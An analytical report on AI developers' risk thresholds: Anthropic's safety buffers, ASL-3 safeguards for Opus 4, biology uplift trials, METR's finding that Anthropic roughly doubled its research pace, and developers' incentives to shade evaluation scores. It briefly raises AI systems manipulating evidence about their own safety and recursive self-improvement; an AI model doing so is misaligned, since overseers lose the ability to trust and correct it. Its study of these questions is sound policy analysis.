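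Choosing the width of a guard band is much harder for AI than for a shaft, because AI developers have no reference model of known danger to check their tests against, as an inspector checks a gauge against a metal block of known size. A developer can calculate the margin it needs for sampling error, but it has to guess how much more to add for weak elicitation or an unrealistic test. EU rules nevertheless require safety margins, and Anthropic's first policy included a numerical one.

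### The sixfold buffer

Anthropic's 2023 policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs) by analogy with the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level required stronger safeguards than the one below. Anthropic worried that a model could pass from one level to the next during training, before anyone retested it.

Anthropic measured progress in "effective compute", which is roughly the computing power it would take to train an equally capable model without improvements in training methods. It promised to test for dangerous capabilities each time effective compute increased fourfold, and at least every three months to catch improvements from other sources. It aimed to design tests that would give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous.

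Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units. With a sixfold buffer, the tests should give a warning at 100. A model at 99 units passes, and training continues. With a fourfold testing interval, the next test comes by 396 units. The model fails it, and Anthropic pauses training at about two-thirds of the dangerous level. Because the buffer is larger than the interval, training could also continue safely during testing.

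The arithmetic is sound, but testers have only scores and can't directly measure how much more effective compute would make a model dangerous. For autonomous capabilities, such as setting up computer systems and spreading to other machines, Anthropic tried to create the buffer by setting the cutoff at half of the test tasks. To tell whether this gave a sixfold margin, it would have needed to know how quickly scores rise with effective compute and what score corresponds to real danger.

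The test also had only five tasks, which Anthropic listed as placeholders, so a model would have reached the cutoff by passing three. A model with an independent 60% chance of passing each task would have missed the cutoff about 32% of the time. Anthropic intended to improve the tasks and meant them to be easier than the activity it feared, but five were too few to support a precise margin.

In October 2024, Anthropic removed the sixfold figure, explaining that the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions" about the right buffer. It also stopped using tests specified in advance, which it thought could miss new risks or be too strict. Instead, the company had to make a positive case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold. It kept the fourfold interval between full rounds of testing but extended the time limit from three months to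 six, because the shorter limit had forced staff to put frequent testing ahead of good testing.

Anthropic was right that it could not justify the number six, but uncertainty about how large a margin should be is normally a reason to make it larger. Engineers often use round-number safety factors that they could not derive exactly. The better argument for removing the number is that it suggested a precision the tests didn't have. Anthropic could have kept a rough minimum and promised to revise it. Once "sufficiently far" replaced the number, outsiders could no longer check whether the company had left the margin it promised.

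Some of the margin remained in other forms. Under the version in force in May 2025, Anthropic had to consider improvements that a moderately well-funded group could make to a model after testing, including a group that had stolen it. If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase in effective compute until the next level of safeguards was in place. This limit was optional, so the main protection when a model was near a threshold was the rule for unclear evidence.

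### A decision without proof

Anthropic's 2025 policy put the burden of proof on the company. To keep using ordinary safeguards, it had to show that it had considered the most likely and most serious threats, that its tests gave strong evidence that the model lacked the relevant skills, and that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not elicit much more capability from the model. It also had to forecast, informally, how further training and better elicitation would change the results by the next round of tests. If it could not show that the model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed that threshold.

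A rule like this lets people decide uncertain cases without claiming to know more than they do. Anthropic expected to need it, and predicted in a footnote to the policy that there might be a substantial period in which models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but the company still could not rule the risk out.

This happened in May 2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, its first use of them. The relevant threshold resembled the current one for known weapons but also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold but could no longer clearly rule it out. It said it might remove the extra safeguards if it later found the model was below the threshold.

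The safeguards had two parts. Classifiers would block a narrow range of requests about these weapons, supported by monitoring and by payments to outsiders who found ways around the classifiers. More than 100 security controls would make the model's weights harder to steal. One control limited how fast data could leave Anthropic's secure systems, so a thief would need a long time to copy out the weights, which are very large files. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing these measures before it had a model that needed them.

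That preparation made a false stop much less harmful. Anthropic could still release Opus 4, so if it had been too cautious, the main downsides would be extra computing, work to maintain the safeguards and some blocked questions from legitimate users. In the earlier formula, suppose releasing a dangerous model is 99 times as bad as withholding a safe one, and the safeguards reduce the benefits of release by 1%. If they prevent nearly all the harm, they are worth using whenever the chance of danger is above about 1 in 10,000. Withholding the model would be worthwhile only above 1 in 100. Being unable to rule out danger is therefore a good reason to add safeguards, but may not be a good enough reason to withhold a model.

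### The trial behind the decision

The most direct evidence about Opus 4 came from an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do a task with AI than without it. Anthropic's comparison group had internet access because the internet is the easiest alternative for a real attacker.

Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources. The others could also use a version of Claude that had research tools and its safeguards removed, but they received no advice on how to use it. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans on the main steps an attacker would have to complete.

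| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70× |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53× |

Anthropic had two cutoffs for uplift, the ratio between the scores. Uplift of 2.8× or less would keep the risk acceptable, while 5× or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4 was below the lower cutoff, but Anthropic decided that it was too close to count as a pass.

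The error ranges support that decision. The control group averaged 25%, so the 2.8× cutoff was 70%, seven points above Opus 4's average. If the eight to ten people in the control group had averaged 22% instead, the same Opus 4 score would have been over the cutoff.

The width of the uncertainty depends on what the ± figures mean. If they are standard deviations among individual participants and each group had nine people, a 95% interval for Opus 4's uplift runs from about 1.8× to 3.6×. If they are 95% margins for the group averages, it runs from about 1.4× to 4.4×. Both intervals include 2.8×. For Sonnet 4, the upper end would be about 2.5× under the first reading and 3.0× under the second, so this trial alone might not have ruled out a 2.8× uplift even for the weaker model. The Sonnet 4 group had also used an earlier version of the model that was probably less capable than the final one.

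No result could have reached the upper cutoff of 5×, because the control group averaged 25% and even perfect plans would have produced an uplift of only 4×. Anthropic also listed an alternative cutoff of 0.8 in "raw uplift". If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, as it seems to, it was also impossible to reach, because the largest possible gain was 75 points. With this control score, the trial could rule out the danger or leave it uncertain, but could not confirm it.

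Besides the trial, Anthropic considered an assessment by Deloitte's biosecurity specialists, who questioned the models for three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process. Other evidence suggested lower risk. Every trial participant's plan contained critical failures, and Opus 4 did better than experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, far below the cutoff of 27. Anthropic considered the human grading of those answers unreliable, but even a fairly large error would have left the score below the cutoff.

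The company also doubted that written plans were a good substitute for the real activity. A plan doesn't show whether its author can obtain the materials, handle them or keep going after repeated failures. To be cautious, Anthropic used a similar uplift cutoff for both. It was not sure how to convert uplift in a trial into uplift in the world, and relied on a probabilistic model for its best estimates. Ho and Berg (2025) took up the same question in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, soon after the ASL-3 decision.

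### The same question in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that began a month after Opus 4's release and tested laboratory work instead of written plans. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups: 77 used AI and the internet, and 76 used the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Opus 4, without safety classifiers.

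Participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus they produced was a harmless kind used in research. They had no instructions or teachers, and had to choose which materials to order from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

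The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data were therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

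Too few people succeeded for the trial to answer its main question well. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, which would have produced about 14 and 31 successes. The internet group's actual success rate was 6.6%. Doubling the odds of success would have raised that to about 12%, and the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting such an increase. Reading "no significant difference" as "no difference" would therefore be a serious mistake.

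Measures of partial progress were more informative. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. This difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

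The researchers then combined the evidence from all the tasks in a statistical model, which gave an estimated uplift of 1.42× for a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range from 0.74× to 2.62×. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

The top of that range is slightly below the 2.8× that Anthropic had considered acceptable. Read literally, the laboratory trial came closer to ruling out the danger than the trial of written plans had. But Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image for the AI to examine, and people who used AI more did no better at growing cells. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Better models and more skilful users could change the result considerably. However,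 the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that the trial would find success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. A member of the research team, writing for METR (2026), reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat. The trial also provided a baseline for novices, which had been a major point of disagreement. With that baseline, people could much better interpret a later trial that found AI raised success by 15 percentage points.

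Even a clear result would still have to be converted into an estimate of risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a finding of 5× uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. A fivefold increase in laboratory success would not mean a fivefold increase in risk, because an attacker also needs the intention, the materials and a way to release the weapon.

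### The grey zone

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's 2026 policy, has described a "grey zone" in which a developer cannot show that a risk is low but also cannot convince others that it is high. Anthropic entered this zone with Opus 4. More than nine months later, after considerable effort, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk from known biological weapons was high.

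This zone is harder to narrow than the range from 52 to 68 in the biology example, which the hypothetical developer can narrow by adding tasks. The laboratory trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and AI companies released four new frontier models while it was running. People are already using the next generation of models by the time researchers have measured how much one generation helps.

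Karnofsky thinks the original policies wrongly assumed a single risk line that companies would reach early enough to avoid serious danger, but with enough evidence to persuade governments to act. If the evidence remains ambiguous for years, a company that pauses alone may only convince others that it is raising a false alarm. He also thought that the next level of safeguards, which would have to withstand governments' attempts to steal model weights, could not be ready in time without a pause that might last years.

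This is a strong argument against requiring a long pause after every failure to prove safety, but a weaker one against putting the burden of proof on the company. The ASL-3 decision worked because the consequence was manageable and the safeguards were nearly ready. A policy could keep the burden on the company and require a series of less drastic measures, such as limited access, more monitoring or slower internal use, while reserving a pause for stronger evidence of danger.

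Anthropic still uses the cautious default for known weapons. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, it treats the model as having the capability and applies the same ASL-3 protections as for an earlier model. It therefore does not need to settle whether each new model has crossed the threshold.

The researcher writing for METR suggests running large trials about every six months and using them to check the quicker tests that companies can run before each release. Companies would build safeguards before a trial showed they were necessary, and decide in advance what result would require them. If a trial then found more uplift than expected, a company could tighten the safeguards on a model already in use.

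For a few months, people might have access to a model with weaker safeguards than it needed. That may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely in that time and the company runs the model on its own servers. This approach would not work if the company had published the model's weights, because people could keep using their copies whatever the trial found.

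## A threshold in dispute: has AI doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress?

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends partly on how fast its models would have improved without AI's help. Anthropic has no control group for this, unlike a laboratory trial that can compare novices who use AI with novices who don't. In August 2026, the company reported that it was still below the threshold. On November 5, METR said it was plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, and on November 10 Anthropic declared that the threshold had been met.

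Anthropic set the threshold because faster AI research could bring on every other danger sooner. AI could help build better AI, which would then help even more, a process called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic might then have to use safeguards designed for one generation of models on the next before anyone had tested them.

### What counts as doubling

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second, which is the one in dispute, is "dramatic acceleration".

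Dramatic acceleration requires that Anthropic observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be double the fastest Anthropic has recorded without such help over at least three generations of models. Automated research or engineering, as opposed to more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

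Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Because progress in AI multiplies, this is a bigger change than it sounds. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, for a combined gain of 9×. Two such years bring 9 × 9, so the company would need a gain of 81× in one year, not 18×. In general,

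acceleration = log(this year's gain) / log(normal yearly gain)

A gain of 18× would be an acceleration of only 1.3.

If computing power still grows 3× in the year, better algorithms have to supply the other 27×, which is three years of their usual progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much extra labour this might take. In a simple economic model, progress on algorithms depends equally on researchers' labour and on the computing power they have for experiments:

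rate of progress on algorithms ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

To triple the rate at which algorithms improve with the same computing power, a company would need nine times as much labour. If AI only doubled every researcher's productivity, algorithms would improve about 1.4 times as fast, and the overall pace in Anthropic's example would rise by about 21%. A company's staff could therefore become several times more productive while its overall pace remained well below the threshold.

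### The wording changes

Anthropic was already having trouble defining this threshold before the current policy. In March 2025 it split an earlier version of the threshold into two levels, one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatically accelerating progress, each with its own required safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy as version 3.0, replacing the fixed lists of safeguards, which it had found too rigid, with a request for a strong safety argument.

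Version 3.1 followed on April 2 and changed how Anthropic would decide whether the threshold had been met. The company described the revision as mostly clarification, but said it had made some substantive changes to match its original intent.

Under version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, AI does not meet the threshold if it only offsets a slowdown in progress. Suppose an index of AI capabilities used to rise by 10 points a year, but would now rise by only 5 without AI's help because good ideas have become harder to find. If AI brings the rate back up to 10, it has doubled what the pace would otherwise be, but progress is no faster than it used to be. Anthropic argued that if other factors keep cancelling out AI's contribution, the trend may continue instead of speeding up, and the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement. It conceded that the threshold "has proven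 difficult to operationalize".

The argument makes sense given that aim. But the revision removed one way of crossing the threshold, a week before the date METR later used when asking whether Anthropic had crossed it. The change probably didn't decide the August result, because Anthropic's progress was speeding up, not holding steady.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its February Risk Report, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR objected that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, the framing was poor, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, and recommended evidence that would give earlier warning.

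By August, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based evaluations had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the top for the results to show further progress. Anthropic's conclusion about pace drew on leading indicators, measures that should change before a finished model shows the improvement. Anthropic did not publish enough about them for a reader to repeat the calculation.

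The public report found that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Zinner, the company was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but believed AI had since become a key reason the faster trend was continuing. It rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as "low", with less confidence than before.

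The private version was less definite. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It thought "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

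METR was right about this. In Anthropic's example, an acceleration of 1.97 would mean a yearly gain of 76× instead of 81×, and nobody can measure progress that precisely. Anthropic had a graded estimate, with a central value and a view about which way it might be wrong, but told the public only that it was "less than 2", which is equally true of 1.97 and 1.1.

Confidentiality is a weak excuse for leaving the number out. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review, but the review still included the 1.97 figure. Rivals could also learn very little about how to go faster from a single overall figure.

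### What METR concluded about July

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low. The review also found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic leaned toward thinking it had not. These views are compatible, since someone who sees a 35% chance that the company crossed the threshold can call that plausible and still think it unlikely.

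The outcome therefore depended on the burden of proof. Anthropic could not rule out that it had crossed the threshold, so its 2025 policy would have required it to act as though it had. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met only if Anthropic determines that it is, so the company still counted as below it.

The review came out 113 days after July 15. If Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, it made as much progress in that time as it used to make in seven and a half months.

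### METR's estimate for October

METR published a second document the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people had worked at the company for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The team did not test the unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

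The main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR compared how fast the index had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing it | 1.1× to 2.9× |
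| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | About 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would not be surprising |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumed distribution of task difficulty. Changing that distribution alone can move the estimate anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most alternatives fit the data about equally well. The overall judgement also applies only to well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade. Nobody knows how well it carries over to open-ended work, such as deciding which experiment to try next.

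A single large improvement can also look like a faster pace. If the index normally rises 10 points a year but one unusually good model adds an extra 9, that year's rise is 19, as if the pace had nearly doubled. METR's data on unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger called thezvi earlier in this report, notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had estimated about 1.7× in a recent system card, and that adding newer internal models raised this to about 1.9×. Someone who could see only public releases could reasonably have argued that the underlying pace had not changed.

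METR does not seem to have gone looking for a dramatic result. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected substantial acceleration.

### Twice as fast as what?

Much of the disagreement is about the baseline. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra interprets the threshold as requiring progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI to be plausibly responsible. METR's estimate of about 2 seems to satisfy both conditions.

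However, Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it was. The lower figure for all developers is consistent with this. METR suggests two explanations for that figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

The policy also requires progress to be double what Anthropic would expect without AI's help, and this is harder to satisfy. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, with considerable uncertainty. If the old pace is 1 and the new one is 1.9, AI then contributes 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.18, so the actual pace is only 1.6 times as fast:

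1.9 / (1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 1.6

With the same 80% share, the pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one to be double the pace without AI. This assumes that the contributions add together, which they may not. This reading also makes the separate condition about AI's share look almost redundant, so Anthropic may not have meant the rule this strictly. But METR's central estimates can support either answer, depending on how someone reads one sentence of the policy.

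Anthropic's researchers don't agree on how much of the acceleration comes from AI. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra points out that it is close to the roughly tenfold increase in labour that the simple model would now require, once it allows for discoveries getting harder. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and finishing a task faster may not help if the next step is to wait for a training run.

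Readers can't resolve this themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This matters for the policy's last condition, but the public can't verify it. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

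In reply, Sam McCandlish, the Responsible Scaling Officer, reported reaching many of the same conclusions as METR and said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said they protected commercially sensitive details that could help other labs go faster.

### Three filings and a system card

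Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR finished its work. In the United States, a company must first file a registration statement describing its business and the risks to investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) was the first of three versions in about two weeks. Zinner compares what the company wrote in each.

| Date | Document | Anthropic's statement |
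|---|---|---|
| October 26 | First filing | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| November 2 | First amendment | It had missed one in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 9 | Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | This model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | Second amendment | It had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models |

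In the last version, Anthropic also removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

The statements of November 9 and 10 can both be true. The system card covers one model, whereas the pace of progress depends on a series of models. The policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed. Suppose progress up to Mythos 5.2 was 1.8 times as fast as the baseline, and early results from the next models led Anthropic to expect 2.3 times. Anthropic could then correctly report that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold but that the company had. Mythos 5.2 also did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's whole research staff, so the first way of meeting the threshold did not apply.

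A good reason to count expectations is that by the time finished models show that progress has doubled, the research that produced them is over and precautions for it come too late. Anthropic's admission that it had missed an earlier acceleration strengthens this argument. But outsiders can't check a forecast without seeing the evidence for it, and in the filing Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when.

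Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) have since published METR's tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They concluded that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. This is consistent with acceleration, but it doesn't show whether the pace of Anthropic's progress has doubled, because the tests don't cover the unreleased models that Anthropic uses internally.

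### What the line and the grade each contributed

Others could challenge Anthropic's claim because the threshold was a specific number, 2. If the company had written only that AI made its research "significantly faster", METR could hardly have objected that the true figure was 1.97. The threshold also led the company to commit publicly, first to "no" and then to "yes", so people can now compare a dated statement with later evidence.

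The threshold was much less useful for judging danger. Nothing important changes between a 1.97-fold and a 2.03-fold speedup, and METR agreed that risk from the July models was low even though it could not tell which side of the threshold they were on. If crossing it had automatically stopped all development, a difference too small to measure would have determined whether work continued.

The grade avoided that problem because it took into account the models' capabilities and the safeguards in place. But "low" described the risk from models that existed in July, and the main worry about self-improvement is how quickly that assessment could go out of date. A published range for the pace of progress, updated every few months, would have given more warning than either the grade or the threshold, and Anthropic had most of what it needed to publish one in August.

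### After the announcement

Declaring the threshold met did not require Anthropic to stop or slow down. Version 3.4 lists measures that the company plans to take at this level:

- complete ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers
- keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff or by AI systems
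- assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by examining their internal workings
- make its own testers better at finding jailbreaks than everyone in its bug-bounty programme combined
- publish the results in Risk Reports that at least one outside party reviews

Anthropic told investors that as AI does more of the work, the company may lose track of processes that then become hard for people to understand or control. The logs address this danger. These plans are substantial, and some were probably under way already, but the policy sets no deadline for them and does not make further acceleration depend on finishing them.

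Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole. A developer at this level should be able to argue strongly that even a leading state could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, and that its own chief executive could not get around the internal controls. It should also account for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence about their own safety. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own. It promises to delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one can make a convincing case for safety and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Either kind of evidence would be hard to get, since competitors also keep their best models private.

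The requirement for a full outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports is also ambiguous. If Anthropic met the threshold because of models it has yet to build, it could argue that no existing model triggers the requirement. METR's reviews show that the company will sometimes accept outside scrutiny voluntarily, but it kept the right to redact those reviews.

Two days after the declaration, Zinner had found no separate announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. In the filing, the company wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" and would publish more. Anthropic's executives decided to delay its next model that month, but the policy did not require a delay when the threshold was met. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan and warning investors that Anthropic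 would lose to its rivals without it.

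## Incentives to land just under the line

Anthropic had to judge whether AI had doubled the pace of its own progress, and the answer had consequences for Anthropic itself. AI developers are usually in this position. They choose the tests, run them and interpret the results, and they lose time or money if a result falls on the wrong side of a cutoff. This can affect the outcome even if nobody lies, because staff who look for mistakes in every alarming result but accept every reassuring one will clear too many models.

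### Five ways to get under a cutoff

Suppose the developer's model solves 62 of the 100 biology tasks, and the highest score that permits release is 59. The developer has five ways to get the model released.

| Route | Example | What an outsider could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Change the system | Remove hazardous papers from the training data, or train the model to fail this kind of question | Whether the score also falls on a different test of the same ability |
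| Change the test | Use simpler prompts, fewer software tools or fewer attempts per task | The test conditions, if the developer publishes them, and whether other testers get higher scores |
| Repeat the test | Run it three times and report the lowest score | The number of runs, if the developer has to log them all |
| Reinterpret the result | Argue that some tasks were flawed, or that 62 does not amount to "significant help" | The original score, and whether the developer questions low scores as closely as high ones |
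| Move the line | Raise the cutoff from 60 to 65 | The old and new policies, and the date of the change |

A developer can make the model safer only by changing the system, and not every change does so. If the developer removes hazardous virology papers from the training data, the model may give a novice less help. If the developer instead trains the model to fail questions like those on the test, the score can fall just as far while the model still helps with hazardous tasks the test leaves out. Testers can tell these cases apart by using tasks the developer has never seen, because a real loss of ability should lower the score on those tasks too.

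A real change can also be too small to matter. A developer that planned to use 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations in training could stop at 0.99 × 10²⁵ and stay under the EU's compute line. This would be honest, but the model would be almost exactly as capable, so safety would not improve.

Reinterpreting a test result is harder to judge because the new interpretation is sometimes correct. OpenAI had good reason to distrust Astra's perfect score on known software flaws, and built a new test. A developer that only wanted a pass could have dismissed the score without building another test.

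The effect of repeating a test is easy to calculate. A model with a true success rate of 62% has about a 30% chance of passing the 100-task test by luck. Over three independent attempts, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

If the developer had to average the three runs instead, the chance of a false pass would be about 22%. If it had to pass all three, the chance would be about 3%, but that rule would also hold back nearly half of the models with a true rate of 55%. A policy's error rate is therefore undetermined unless the policy specifies how to combine repeated runs. These figures assume new tasks for each run. Rerunning the same tasks would produce more similar results, so the developer would gain less from trying again.

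### How far it pays to go

A simple model shows which results a company has most reason to distort. Suppose crossing the line costs the company 8 units, and shifting a score by d points costs d²/2. The cost might include extra work, objections from staff and the risk of embarrassment. Shifting a score is worthwhile if

d²/2 < 8, which means d < 4

The company breaks even on a shift of exactly 4 points. If it makes that shift too, it lowers the score of every system up to 4 points over the line and leaves the rest alone. In the biology example, models that should score 60, 61, 62 or 63 all get a reported score of 59. If models are equally common at each true score, four out of five with a reported score of 59 are really over the line.

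Suppose the consequence is graded instead, so that the company loses 1 unit for each point of its reported score. Shading the score by d points reduces that loss by d units but adds a loss of d²/2, so the best choice is d = 1. The company shades every score by one point, whether the true score is 20 or 90. This spreads the distortion over the whole scale instead of concentrating it near the line, as a gate does.

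Smoothing the penalty still leaves distortion. In this model, if AI systems are spread evenly over the scale, the total shift in their scores depends only on the total penalty. A single 8-unit penalty affects systems over a 4-point stretch and shifts them by 2 points on average. Four 2-unit penalties, spaced five points apart, each affect systems over a 2-point stretch and shift them by 1 point on average. The total shift is 8 in both cases, but with four steps no score is wrong by more than 2 points.

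Small errors in every score are usually less of a problem than errors concentrated just under the gate. If readers know that every score is one point too low, they can add the point back, and the models are still ranked correctly. But when a model's reported score is 59, just under the gate, readers can't tell whether that is its real score or whether a 63 was lowered so the model would pass.

The company also has less reason to cheat when crossing the line costs it less. If crossing costs 50 units instead of 8, perhaps because it means a long pause, the company will shift scores by up to 10 points. If the company can satisfy the rule by installing safeguards that cost 2 units, it will spend no more than 2 units to avoid them, so it will shift scores by at most 2 points.

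### What carmakers and taxpayers did

In economics, a notch is a point where a tiny change causes a large jump in tax. The US Gas Guzzler Tax on inefficient cars has a series of them. A car rated at 14.5 miles per gallon carries a tax of $4,500, while one rated at 14.4 carries $5,400, so raising the rating by a tenth of a mile per gallon saves $900 per car.

Sallee and Slemrod (2010), in *Car Notches*, counted the taxed models that landed right beside a notch between 1991 and 2009. They found 150 just on the favourable side and 99 just on the other. If carmakers had ignored the notches, chance would have put that many on the favourable side less than once in a thousand times. The imbalance is consistent with carmakers having moved about a fifth of the models that would otherwise have just missed the favourable side. The tax was very likely the cause, because the pattern did not appear among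 cars too efficient to owe it or among light trucks, which are exempt.

Much of the improvement was probably real, though tiny. Carmakers can fit lighter parts, use low-friction lubricants or add a spoiler late in a car's development, once early tests show it is close to a notch. Repeating the official test would have helped them less, because US rules require carmakers to report every valid test and average the results. But the tax gave carmakers a large reward for a small saving in fuel, and Sallee and Slemrod estimate that the adjustments around notches did more economic harm than good.

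Carmakers also responded to a line that had no tax attached. US fuel labels show whole numbers, so a car that gets 29.49 miles per gallon on the highway is labeled 29 and one that gets 29.50 is labeled 30. Sallee and Slemrod found evidence that carmakers adjusted their cars so that the mileage would round up. Risk grades in words could have the same effect. If the public sees only "low" or "medium", a company has a reason to land just under the boundary between them, even though crossing it triggers no rule.

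Taxpayers also bunch below income tax thresholds, though less reliably. In Pakistan, moving into a higher tax bracket used to raise the rate on a person's whole income, so someone who earned slightly more could take home less. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, found sharp bunching just below the cutoffs. But among people who would have been better off with a lower income, about 90% of wage earners and 50% to 80% of the self-employed did not respond. Inattention and poor knowledge of the tax system seem to explain much of this. An AI company that wrote its own threshold is unlikely to overlook it, so carmakers are probably the better comparison.

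A 2008 reform let Pakistani wage earners choose a tax schedule in which crossing a cutoff raised the rate only on income above it. Bunching at the old notches disappeared, and Kleven and Waseem found no statistically significant bunching at the new cutoffs. This is good evidence that more gradual consequences reduce the incentive to land just under a particular line.

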